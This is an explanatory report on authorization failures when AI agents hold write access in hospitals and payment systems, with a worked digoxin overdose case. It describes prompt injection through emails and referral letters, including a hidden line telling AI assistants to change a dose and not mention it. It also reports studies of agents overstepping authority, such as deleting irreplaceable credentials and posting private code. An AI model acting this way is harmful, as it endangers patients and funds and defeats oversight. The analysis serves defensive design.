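# AI agents with write access in hospitals, power grids, freight and payments: what can go wrong, why authorization keeps failing, and what assurance would be needed

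## What does it mean to give an AI agent write access?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, without a person directing each step. While a chatbot can tell a user that two appointments clash, an agent can find the clash in the calendar, move one of the appointments and email everyone who planned to attend. The agent's model is usually a large language model, which developers train on huge amounts of text until it can produce text of its own, including commands for other software.

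Write access is permission to change something in a system, whether by creating, editing, deleting, sending, switching or paying. An agent with only read access can still do harm by leaking or misreporting what it finds, but it can't act on a poor choice by the model to alter a patient's record, open a circuit breaker or make a payment. Write access lets it do so.

Organisations want agents in these roles because they can complete tasks that older tools only advised on, and can do so faster and more cheaply than staff. Operators of critical infrastructure also hope for better decisions and service. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, lists these benefits alongside the risks.

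The move from reading to writing is already visible in public agent tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 such tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026, and separates those that read or analyse data from "action" tools, which change something outside the agent. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over that period. Stein could not observe whether anyone ran the downloaded tools, and 90% of the downloads were for software work. Most action tools perform medium-stakes tasks such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions are growing fast. The count would not include private connections inside a hospital or control room, so the figures indicate the overall trend but are a poor guide to any one sector.

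### One task, from request to result

Take a harmless task. A ward manager types a request to the hospital's scheduling agent: move Thursday's staff meeting to Friday morning.

The application that hosts the agent passes this request to the model, together with a list of the available tools that gives each tool's name, description and arguments. The model works out a plan (look up the meeting, find a free slot, move it) and then produces a tool call, which is a structured request for another system to act. The call might name the tool "update_event" and supply two arguments, the meeting's identifier and the new time. Real calls are about this simple. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard through which many agents reach their tools, illustrates its July 2026 version with a call that consists mainly of the tool name "search" and the search term "otters".

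The calendar has not changed yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains, "The model never runs anything on its own." Usually, the host application reads the name and arguments from the call, runs the operation, and returns the result to the model as text. The model then produces another call or a final answer. Rescheduling one meeting might take three or four rounds, and a long task might take hundreds.

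To run the operation, the host application attaches a credential, which is a key, token or password that proves identity to a system and usually carries permissions. The calendar service then makes two separate checks. Authentication establishes who is making the request, and here the token shows that it comes from the scheduling agent. Authorization determines whether the requester may take the requested action, in this case moving the meeting. People often confuse the two. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, stresses that a valid token from a known agent does not establish that the agent may take a particular action for a particular person. If both checks pass, the service moves the meeting and sends back a confirmation.

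The hospital could check permission at almost any point along the path. Surapani and colleagues count at least six places:

- Beside the model, a filter can reject a call by its tool name or arguments before the call goes anywhere.
- In the program that runs the agent, a check can compare the call with the original task and with earlier steps.
- A wrapper around the calendar tool can refuse certain arguments, such as an attendee from outside the hospital.
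- A gateway in front of the calendar service can inspect the token and the operation.
- A sandbox, meaning a closed-off computing environment, can block files, programs and network connections that the agent has no need for.
- The calendar service can run its own check before it changes anything.

Checks near the model have the most information about the task, but they miss calls that take another route. Checks near the calendar are much harder to bypass, but often the only information available there is whose credential came with the call. A policy enforcement point is a component outside the model that allows or blocks each call according to set rules.

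Such a check can enforce only the limits in the permission's scope, which is the set of actions, objects, amounts and times it covers. For the ward manager's request, a well-fitted scope would cover one meeting, one new date and messages to the people invited, and would expire within minutes. Ordinary tokens have broader scopes, such as "email.send", which covers sending email regardless of the recipient or the task. That falls short of least privilege, the rule that a user or program should hold only the permissions its present task needs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives two everyday breaches of the rule: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, and an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

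The model receives whatever the calendar returns as text, alongside the manager's request. Suppose the notes of one invitation contain a line asking for salary information to be sent to an outside address. If the model follows that line, it is a prompt injection, meaning text placed in material an agent reads that the model then follows as an instruction. Whoever wrote the line needed no password, because the resulting tool call carries the agent's own valid credential.

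### Whose authority the agent uses

A principal is any person, organisation or program whose authority counts when a system permits or refuses an action. Even the rescheduled meeting involves several. Surapani and colleagues arrange them in five layers, which in the ward manager's case look like this:

| Layer | In the example | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| User | The ward manager | Makes the request, and may move the ward's own meetings |
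| Deploying organisation | The hospital | Chooses the model and tools, issues the credential, sets the rules |
| Main agent | The scheduling agent | Turns the request into steps and picks the tools |
| Sub-agent | A helper that the main agent starts to compare staff diaries | Does one part of the work |
| Tool endpoint | The calendar service | Carries out the change |

Authority should narrow with each step of delegation. The helper that compares diaries needs to read them but should not be able to move anything in them. Hospital policy and the ward manager's own permissions both limit what the agent may do. The manager may request something that policy forbids, and the hospital may have connected tools that the manager has no right to use. In practice, much of this information is lost as the request is passed along, and the calendar service may receive a credential that identifies the agent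 but not the manager or the request. Such gaps allow several related failures, including the confused deputy, in which someone who lacks authority gets a trusted program to use its own.

The tool endpoint receives the model's commands and also supplies the text that shapes the next command, including text that strangers wrote.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, define delegation as a transfer of authority together with responsibility and accountability. An agent needs only a credential to take on the authority, but it cannot lose a licence or pay damages, so the people and organisations in the upper two layers have to answer for the outcome.

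### Neither a script nor an employee

Software had write access long before AI agents. Banks have run overnight payment scripts for decades, and utilities have long relied on automatic controllers. A fixed script's possible actions are known in advance, because an engineer can read the code and list every command it can issue. The engineer can then test those commands and give the script's account only the permissions they require.

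That method fails with an agent, which chooses its tools as it works, uses what it reads to make later choices and may pass parts of the job to sub-agents. Adding a tool can also expand the agent's range of possible actions without any change to its code. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that identical prompts can lead to different actions because of randomness in the model or small differences in context. A successful test run is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about a script.

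Controls designed for human staff do not always work for agents, though managers are tempted to treat an agent as a junior colleague because employees interpret vague goals too. A clerk works slowly enough that a colleague might notice a misread instruction after only a few wrong payments, and a supervisor can ask what the clerk was thinking. Agents can outpace the people who monitor them, as the six agencies warn. An agent will explain an action on request, but nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the process that led to the action.

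Employees also question or refuse instructions. A pharmacist who receives an odd order, for example, may ring the doctor. Tomašev and colleagues argue that AI agents may be reluctant to challenge or refuse a request, because current models tend to agree and follow instructions. They borrow a term from management theory, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. For a current model, that range covers roughly everything that does not trigger a safety filter, and in a chain of agents a small misreading can pass from one to the next unquestioned.

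These differences cause problems for role-based access control, the most common way of granting permissions. An administrator assigns permissions to a role, such as nurse, dispatcher or accounts clerk, and everyone in that role receives all of them. The permissions are always broader than any single task requires, but this rarely matters when the user is a person with a settled job who works at human speed, uses only the permissions the work calls for, and expects to answer for misuse. An agent in the clerk's role gets the same permissions without these limits on how it uses them. Surapani and colleagues make a similar point about a "support assistant" role, which is too coarse because its permissions ought to vary with the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data.

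### Office systems and physical systems

The effect of write access also depends on the kind of system the tool call reaches. Office information technology (IT) handles records, messages and money. Operational technology (OT) is the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as breakers, pumps and ventilation. OT also includes building management and fire control systems, so a hospital has plenty of it.

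Engineers often describe the relation between the two with the Purdue model, which arranges systems in levels. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, the supervisory systems that operators watch at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. According to CISA and its partners, predictive machine-learning models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, while large language models are typically used at the business levels, sometimes with data that operators have exported from the plant. One reason is that control equipment may need a response faster than an AI system can deliver it. Another is physical safety. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, and they urge caution with any AI that directly influences control, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

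Agents on the office side can also do harm. Medication orders, load assignments and payment instructions are all entries in IT systems, and each has its effect once a nurse, a driver or a bank acts on it. Whether an action can be undone is often a better guide to the stakes than which side the agent is on. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email or flagging a database entry, which are reversible, with sending the email, deleting the database or executing a trade.

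### A scale of autonomy

How much an agent may do alone is a matter of degree, and engineers have graded it for a long time. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled work under the sea. Among recent versions, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, use four levels for medicine and stop at supervised agents, which might draft an order and queue it for a clinician's signature. For systems with physical or financial effect, the most useful thing to grade is what can reach the live system without a person:

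| Level | What the agent may do | Example: paying invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only | Look things up and report | Lists the unpaid invoices |
| 2. Recommend | Propose an action that a person then enters | Suggests which to pay first |
| 3. Draft for approval | Prepare the action in the system for a person to release | Fills in the transfer; a clerk releases it |
| 4. Act within limits | Act alone inside set bounds and refer the rest to a person | Pays known suppliers up to a fixed sum |
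| 5. Act freely | Take any action its tools and credentials allow, while people watch | Pays any invoice from the account |

Limited write access begins at level 3, where the agent creates a draft, and it becomes consequential at level 4. An agent's level depends on what the surrounding software enforces. If the agent's credential can release payments and the model has only a written instruction to wait for the clerk, the agent belongs at level 5, however well it has behaved so far. The common standards leave this enforcement to whoever deploys the agent. The Model Context Protocol requires tool servers to implement access controls, but it only recommends that a human be able to deny a tool call, and it does not prescribe how to ask the human.

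A more capable model doesn't have to sit higher on the scale either. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a less capable one may run unattended on a simple job. They also separate autonomy from the reach of an agent's tools. Their example is an agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator. An agent can do much damage alone only if it has both high autonomy and far-reaching tools. Because autonomy is a design decision, a single agent can also have different levels for different tasks. A hospital might let its agent move meetings at level 4 but hold it to level 2 for medication orders.

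## In what ways does authorization fail when an AI agent acts?

An agent's action can go wrong even though the service that carried it out checked a genuine credential and found the right permission attached. The credential usually carries no information about who asked for this particular action, what limits came with the request, or what has changed since. These gaps lead to six types of failure, which often occur together:

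- Excess permission: the agent holds more authority than its task needs.
- Confused deputy: someone who lacks authority gets a trusted program to use its own.
- Scope loss: a limit set at the start of a task disappears when the agent passes the work to another agent or service.
- Stale permission: a system relies on an approval that it checked once, although circumstances have changed.
- Cumulative excess: every action is within its limit but the total is not.
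- Attribution loss: the log shows a valid identity but not whose instruction, or which content, caused the action.

### Excess permission

Organisations usually set an agent's permissions before it starts work, when nobody knows exactly which tools it will choose. An agent with too few permissions gets stuck halfway through a task, so administrators are tempted to grant too many. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security patches on company devices and has write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its broad write access lets it delete logs even though installing patches doesn't require that permission.

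Excess permission does no damage by itself, but it determines how much damage other failures can do. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that reviewers can miss excess permission if they look at permissions one at a time. An agent that cannot open payroll records may still be able to approve another agent's access to them. It may also be able to write to a file that a more powerful agent reads, and so influence actions it could not take itself.

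### The confused deputy

The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. To collect statistics on how people used the programming language, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to files in SYSX, which also held the billing records in a file called BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

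Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds that none works. Barring the compiler from writing outside the user's own directory would have blocked users who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Barring it from writing to any file in SYSX could have blocked users with legitimate access to that directory. Banning the name BILL would have protected that file but left other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare added the license, which gave the compiler a second source of authority besides the user. The compiler had no way to specify which one to use for a given file.

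Computer scientists call this kind of permission ambient authority. It applies to everything a program does, so the program only has to specify an object and an operation, and the action goes through if it is permitted. An agent with a general-purpose credential is in the same position as the compiler. The model specifies a tool and an account, the host application attaches the credential, and the call doesn't show whether the agent is using the user's authority or its own. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and permits its use.

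*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) expresses the condition in symbols. Let R be the set of permitted (subject, resource) pairs. A confused deputy occurs when (user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R, and the agent accesses the target at the user's request. For example, an employee without access to the human resources database asks an office agent to list everyone's salaries. The agent has access and produces the list.

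AI agents differ from Hardy's compiler in three ways, according to Surapani and colleagues, and all three make the problem harder.

An agent's decisions are probabilistic. A compiler treats the same file name the same way each time, but a model may ignore a suspicious line in one email and follow an identical line in the next.

Authority is also spread over more parties with an AI agent. The compiler combined its user's authority with that of its own license, while even the ward manager's request to move a meeting involved five layers of principals.

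Finally, a hostile request can reach the agent inside the content it reads. At Tymshare, someone had to type the name of the billing file into a command, whereas a prompt injection can sit in an email or a shared document until an agent reads it. The agent cannot ignore emails and documents, because it needs them to do its job. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that information may properly influence a decision without granting any authority. For example, an agent can take the address for a report from a trusted staff directory, but the directory cannot authorize sending the report to additional people.

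### Scope loss

When an agent delegates part of a task, it usually describes that part in its own words and can leave out a limit that existed only in the user's wording. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to compare prices for printer paper but not to order any yet. The agent asks a purchasing sub-agent to get the best deal on printer paper. The sub-agent has its own credential for the supplier's shop, so it places an order. Both agents used valid credentials, but neither the sub-agent nor the shop received the manager's limit.

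Common development tools do little to prevent this by default. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined three toolkits for building agents. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three narrows authority when one agent delegates to another unless the developer adds a mechanism for it. The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules tie each token to a particular server, but they do not narrow permissions from one agent to the next.

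Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents' access, so they have a commercial interest in finding a gap. Their findings on the toolkits are easy to check, though, and none of the toolkits is presented as an authorization system. Their simulation adds less, because its result follows from its setup. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions in the test environment because it inherited the main agent's token, which covered all of them.

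Limits on an agent's authority can also be lost when it passes data or tasks to another service. Zhou and Zhang note that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. An agent allowed to read a contract could therefore exceed its authority by sending the text to an outside translation service. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe that an organisation in a shared environment no longer has unilateral control over the whole system. If its agent delegates a task to a supplier's agent, for example, the organisation can narrow its own agent's permissions but not those of the supplier's agent.

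### Stale permission

Some time always passes between a check and the action that relies on it, and what was checked can change in the meantime. Programmers call this weakness "time-of-check to time-of-use". Agents are prone to it because the model has to process the result of one tool call before it produces the next. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) reviewed 66 multi-step tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment that simulates banking, travel and office work. They judged by hand that in 56 of them, a change between two steps could invalidate what the agent had checked. In one of the simulated environments, the gap between such steps averaged 1.7 seconds. The count does not measure how often such changes occur in practice.

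Web pages can change while an agent is choosing its next action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes how a browser agent captures the state of a page, waits for the model to choose an action, and then applies that action to whatever the page has become. The paper traces the problem to the agent having no way to check the page and act in a single step.

The longer the gap between approval and action, the more can change in between. Suppose a finance director approves a payment on Monday, the agent queues it for Wednesday, and the director cancels the contract on Tuesday. If the payment system checks only that an approval exists, the money still goes out on Wednesday. Zhou and Zhang describe related cases in which a sub-agent may keep working after the main agent has changed its plan, or an agent that never receives a confirmation may repeat an action that had already succeeded.

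Expiry dates on tokens solve only part of this, because a token can remain valid after the task is finished. Surapani and colleagues add that a call may be proper as the first step of a task but not as the fiftieth. Some systems barely check authorization after they start. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a customer support agent that reuses authorization decisions made at start-up, so an attacker who has compromised one of its components can reach account-management functions that should require a new check for every request.

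### Cumulative excess

Most limits apply to one action at a time. If an agent may pay up to $500 without approval, forty payments of $450 would all pass the check and move $18,000 in total. They would pass whether someone had deliberately split a large payment or the agent had repeated a small one by mistake.

A spending limit inside a credential does not necessarily cap total spending. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, includes a budget in each token. The budget is a ceiling for that token, not a running balance, and other software has to add up total spending.

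The problem grows when many agents act at once. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated a company with fifty purchasing agents, each of which could place orders of up to $50,000. The company could tolerate an exposure to unrecoverable losses of $250,000 per trading day. When a price alert prompted many agents to buy at the same time, every order passed its own check, but total exposure exceeded the limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. Exposure stayed within the limit with ten agents and reached 48 times the limit with a thousand.

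The simulation did not use real language models, and much of the increase came simply from adding buyers while keeping the limit the same. The result depends more on the assumption that the agents will react together, which seems reasonable for agents that run on the same model and receive the same alert.

Access to information can add up, just as spending can. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, an assistant allowed to read a calendar, location data, emails and contacts can infer a relationship that none of those sources reveals alone. Actions that are harmless individually can also form a harmful sequence. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and send external email. The agent can leak the documents without breaking either rule, because each check ignores what the agent did before.

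### Attribution loss

A log typically records which credential made a call, when, and what changed. For a human clerk, that is often enough to show who made the decision, since it was normally the person who logged in. But if a finance agent makes a $450 payment with a valid token, the log entry would look the same whether a manager requested the payment, the model misread a request, or a stranger's email contained the instruction.

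An action's history is harder to reconstruct when more agents are involved. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe planning, retrieval and execution agents that jointly produce an error, such as wrongly approving a payment. Each agent handles only part of the work and the logs are fragmented, so investigators struggle to establish which component or design choice caused the error. If staff have set up an agent without registering it, the service it connects to may receive only a generic key.

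Attribution loss can delay discovery of a harmful action, and it leaves an organisation unsure which permission to change and who should answer for the result. It does not cause the action, because it occurs afterwards.

### The invoice case, step by step

Surapani and colleagues trace a path by which a request to read some messages ends in an unauthorized action. With a payment as that action, it runs as follows:

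1. A manager asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The task requires only read access, but the agent can also pass work to a finance sub-agent that makes payments. This is excess permission.
2. The agent opens a message from a stranger. There is no authorization failure yet, because the task requires the agent to read the messages. The stranger's text is now part of the same input as the manager's request, however.
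3. The message asks for a payment, and the model follows it as an instruction. The prompt injection has turned the agent into a confused deputy, which is about to use its authority for a stranger who has none.
4. The agent passes the payment request to the finance sub-agent but leaves out the fact that the manager asked only for a summary. This is scope loss.
5. The sub-agent calls the payment service with a valid credential, and the service pays. If the service relies on an approval that someone gave when the sub-agent was first installed, there is also a stale permission.
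6. The service records a payment by the finance sub-agent. It has no record that a stranger's message started the chain, which is attribution loss.

The example does not involve cumulative excess, but the stranger could cause it by sending forty such messages and requesting slightly less than the payment limit in each.

The payment service correctly identified the sub-agent as the caller. To refuse the payment, it would have needed the original read-only limit, which step 4 had removed.

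### The procurement agent

The May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance describes a scenario in which an organisation uses an agent to manage procurement approvals and communicate with vendors. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and it evaluates these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker uses carefully written requests to modify contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because the actions took place under a trusted identity.

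The agencies name the confused deputy in this scenario. The other types fit it to varying degrees:

| Failure | In the scenario |
|---|---|
| Excess permission | The agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts |
| Confused deputy | The attacker's requests make the agent do what an ordinary user could not |
| Scope loss | A low-risk tool becomes a route to all of the agent's privileges |
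| Stale permission | The organisation evaluated permissions only at deployment |
| Cumulative excess | Possible, if each payment was small enough to avoid an alert, but the scenario gives no amounts |
| Attribution loss | The logs show the trusted agent and not the attacker |

Most of these weaknesses existed before the attack. The organisation had accepted the broad access and the single check for convenience, and the compromised tool mattered only because of what it was connected to.

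### Attackers and mistaken agents

Most of the six failures can happen without an attacker, unlike prompt injection and credential theft. A confused deputy requires someone who lacks authority, but that person may only be curious, like the employee who asked about salaries. A careless summary can cause scope loss, an ordinary delay can make a permission stale, and a repeated payment can lead to cumulative excess. Excess permission and attribution loss are weaknesses in how an organisation has set up its systems, and they make both attacks and mistakes worse.

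Agents also exceed their authority with no outsider involved. In one test in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user casually asks a coding agent to clean up a directory of five files. A cautious agent would delete the obvious rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four agents also deleted an old configuration file holding the only copy of a live system's credentials. They had technical permission to delete it and were following the request literally.

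Zhang, Li and colleagues measured such behaviour on a larger scale in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026). They wrote 286 tasks, each with an instruction and a list of actions that would exceed it, and ran them with four recent models in three agent programs. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. An agent found the correct fix but also posted sensitive code to the forum from the user's account. Agents took at least one of the listed actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The researchers deliberately left those actions technically possible, so the experiment shows what agents do when they have excess permission and only the wording of a request restrains them.

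In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures from the task or its surroundings (23.5% of runs) than with a malicious injection (17.6%). Neither figure is a good estimate for everyday use, because Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from 44 real cases in which agents had already overstepped. Their injections were also fixed in advance, while a real attacker can keep rewriting a message until one version works. The comparison is still a strong reason not to treat authorization as a problem of hostile text alone, since a filter for malicious instructions can't catch an agent that oversteps without receiving any.

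### Permitted but unsafe actions

An agent can cause harm even when none of the six failures occurs. Suppose an accounts agent has exactly the permission it needs, a manager has just approved the payment, the total is within budget and the log is complete. The agent pays a genuine $450 invoice from an account that holds only enough for that afternoon's wages, and the wage payments fail. This is a permitted but unsafe action, one that the agent may take but that is harmful in the current state of the patient, grid, shipment or account.

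*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, formally distinguishes whether an action is authorized from whether it is safe. Let M be a mission that an authorized person has signed, and let Π_M(s, t) be the set of actions that the mission permits in state s at time t. An action a is authorized if a ∈ Π_M(s, t). A separate function, S(s, a), equals 1 if the action is safe in that state and 0 otherwise.

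An action can pass either test and fail the other. If a misleading sign sends a delivery robot to Room 103 instead of Room 101 and the robot gets there without hitting anything, its action is safe but unauthorized. The $450 payment is authorized but unsafe. A digital signature on the mission proves who approved it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the mission is safe. Muruaga proposes a system that takes account of an agent's earlier actions as well as the current one, but excludes the question of "whether a single authorized action is the right one".

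The set Π_M(s, t) depends on the state, so the company could have prevented the wage failure by allowing payments only when enough money would remain for wages. But somebody has to anticipate each such condition, and there are far more of them in a hospital or a power grid than in one bank account.

The rule also depends on accurate information about the current state. The literature review *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) identifies the critical failure in physical systems as acting confidently on a corrupted or incomplete picture of the world, which often goes unnoticed. If the accounts system shows yesterday's balance, the payment passes the new rule too, and the wage payments still fail.

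## What could go wrong in a hospital?

Hospital staff routinely act on records that someone else wrote. A nurse gives the dose on the medication chart without repeating the doctor's reasoning, and a porter takes the patient to whichever scan the schedule lists. An agent that can write to those records can affect patients through staff who have little reason to doubt what they read.

| What the agent writes | Who acts on it | What a wrong entry could do |
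|---|---|---|
| Medication or test order | Pharmacist, nurse, laboratory | Cause an overdose or a missed treatment |
| Message to a patient | The patient | Persuade someone with an emergency to stay at home |
| Appointment | Clinic staff and the patient | Delay a diagnosis |
| Prescription renewal | A local pharmacy | Continue a drug that a doctor would have stopped |
| Billing code | The insurer, and sometimes later clinicians | Get a claim refused, or leave a false diagnosis on file |

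Commercial tools for this work mostly prepare work for a person to approve, which is level 3 on the scale of autonomy. Epic, whose record system many large US hospitals use, announced three assistants in August 2025: Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing offices. Research agents have mostly given advice. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies published up to June 2025 and found that about 59% had not implemented treatment planning or prescribing at all.

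### Prescribing without a doctor's signature

Utah has gone furthest towards letting an AI system prescribe. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with the company Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how a renewal works. A patient confirms their identity online, and a chatbot asks about their prescriptions and medical history and looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to a Doctronic doctor.

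The agent may renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from starting a new drug, changing a treatment plan or handling controlled substances. In Phase 1 a licensed practitioner must authorize every request. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company would check 10% of cases in Phase 2 and a random sample in Phase 3. Utah has therefore approved a path to renewing prescriptions without a practitioner's sign-off on each one, but the pilot was still in Phase 1 seven months after the launch.

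The early results are fairly good, though Doctronic's own physicians supplied them. Over five months the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. After a second review, at least one physician had agreed with 97%. If neither physician agreed at the same rate in Phase 2, about 27 of every 1,000 recommended renewals would go through unchecked even though neither of two doctors would have approved them on the information gathered. Some of those would be harmless. The agent also erred towards caution. Physicians considered 31% of its refusals unnecessary, and the company may adjust it to approve more.

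In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They were worried about side effects and drug interactions in automatic renewals. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. Without that record, an agent could renew a drug that a specialist had advised the patient to stop, if the patient forgot to mention that advice.

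In October Utah approved another pilot, in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must still review every case, and Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. This review puts the Nolla system at level 3 as well, although TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) carried a headline about prescribing "without direct human oversight". A federal bill, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would go further and let AI systems prescribe where state law also authorizes it, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*.

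### How a record system grants permission

An agent in a hospital can access patient records through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that the major record vendors support. FHIR divides records into types of entry, such as "Observation" for a laboratory result, "MedicationRequest" for a medication order and "ServiceRequest" for a referral. The agent sends one kind of request to read entries and another to create them.

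A companion standard, SMART on FHIR, sets out how an outside application gets a token and what the token covers. The token's permissions are called scopes, and each one specifies whose access applies, the type of entry and the operations allowed. For example, "patient/Observation.rs" lets an application read and search one patient's results, while "user/MedicationRequest.cu" lets it create and update medication orders for any patient whose orders the signed-in clinician may change. A hospital can narrow some scopes, for instance to laboratory results only. But the standard has no ready way to limit a scope to a maximum dose, a reason for treatment or the one drug the doctor intended.

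A medication order also has a status, such as "draft" or "active". If the record system accepts only drafts from the agent, the agent is at level 3. If it accepts active orders too, the agent is at level 4 or 5.

Some agents work inside the clinician's session instead, either as a feature of the record software or by operating the screen as a person would. Such an agent may have no separate access token that the hospital could restrict. It can open whatever the clinician can, and the record system may log every change as the clinician's.

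### Why hospitals keep access broad

Hospitals deliberately give clinicians wide permissions because patients move between wards, doctors cover for one another at night, and nobody can list in advance which nurse will need which record. Many hospitals let clinical staff open most records and rely on later reviews of the logs to find misuse.

"Break-glass" access lets a clinician outside the patient's care team open more tightly restricted records immediately by typing a reason. The clinician must justify the access later. An unconscious patient cannot tell an emergency doctor about a severe allergy or a blood thinner, and a ten-minute delay in opening the record could kill the patient. US health privacy rules (HIPAA) therefore require a procedure for emergency access.

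Emergency ("break-the-glass") access depends on people having something to lose, but an agent has nothing to lose and can produce a plausible reason for opening any record. Hospitals could limit emergency access to people. That is harder when a doctor uses it while an agent is running in the same session, because the agent gains the same access unless the software separates the two.

### From a referral letter to the wrong dose

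In an invented case, an 84-year-old woman with poor kidney function takes digoxin, a heart drug, at 125 micrograms a day. Her doctors halved the dose in spring because a blood test found too much of the drug. A new referral letter from an outside clinic still lists the old dose of 250 micrograms. A hospital doctor asks an agent to read the letter and update her medication list.

1. The agent finds 250 micrograms in the letter and 125 in the hospital's record.
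2. The model assumes that the letter is right, because it has the later date.
3. The agent cancels the existing order and creates an active order for 250 micrograms. Both calls carry the doctor's token.
4. The record system authenticates the doctor, finds permission to change medication orders and saves the new one under the doctor's name.
5. The pharmacy system receives the order, and the new dose appears on the ward's medication chart.
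6. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug packet. Both match the order, so the nurse gives the dose.
7. Over the next days the drug builds up in the patient's blood, where it can cause vomiting, confusion and dangerous heart rhythms.

An attacker could get the same result by adding an instruction to the letter, perhaps in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to set the dose to 250 micrograms and not mention it. A filter for injected instructions might catch that line, but not the genuine, outdated letter.

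Hospitals already have several checks between an order and a patient, and they differ in what they could catch here:

| Check | What it compares | Would it stop this order? |
|---|---|---|
| Token and scope | The request with the doctor's permissions | No, the doctor may change medication orders |
| Doctor's signature | The order with the doctor's own judgement | Yes, if the system holds the order as a draft and the doctor notices the new dose |
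| Dose-range alert | The dose with the usual adult range | Probably not, since many adults take 250 micrograms |
| Kidney-function alert | The drug with the latest kidney test | Possibly, if the hospital uses such a rule and nobody overrides the alert |
| Pharmacist's review | The order with the patient's history and results | Probably, if it happens before the first dose |
| Barcode scan | The patient and packet with the order | No, because the order itself is wrong |
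| Pulse check before the dose | The heart rate with a minimum | Only once the drug has slowed the heart |

The automatic checks are good at catching a dose that would be wrong for almost anyone. A tenfold overdose would set off the dose-range alert and alarm the pharmacist. The checks are less good at catching a normal dose that is wrong for one patient, which is the error a model is likely to make when it relies on a plausible document.

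Stopping a drug by mistake could be even harder to catch. If the agent only cancelled the digoxin, there would be no new dose to trigger an alert, no packet to dispense and nothing for the nurse to scan.

The log would list the change under the doctor's name, so an investigator might ask why the doctor doubled the dose and never look at the letter.

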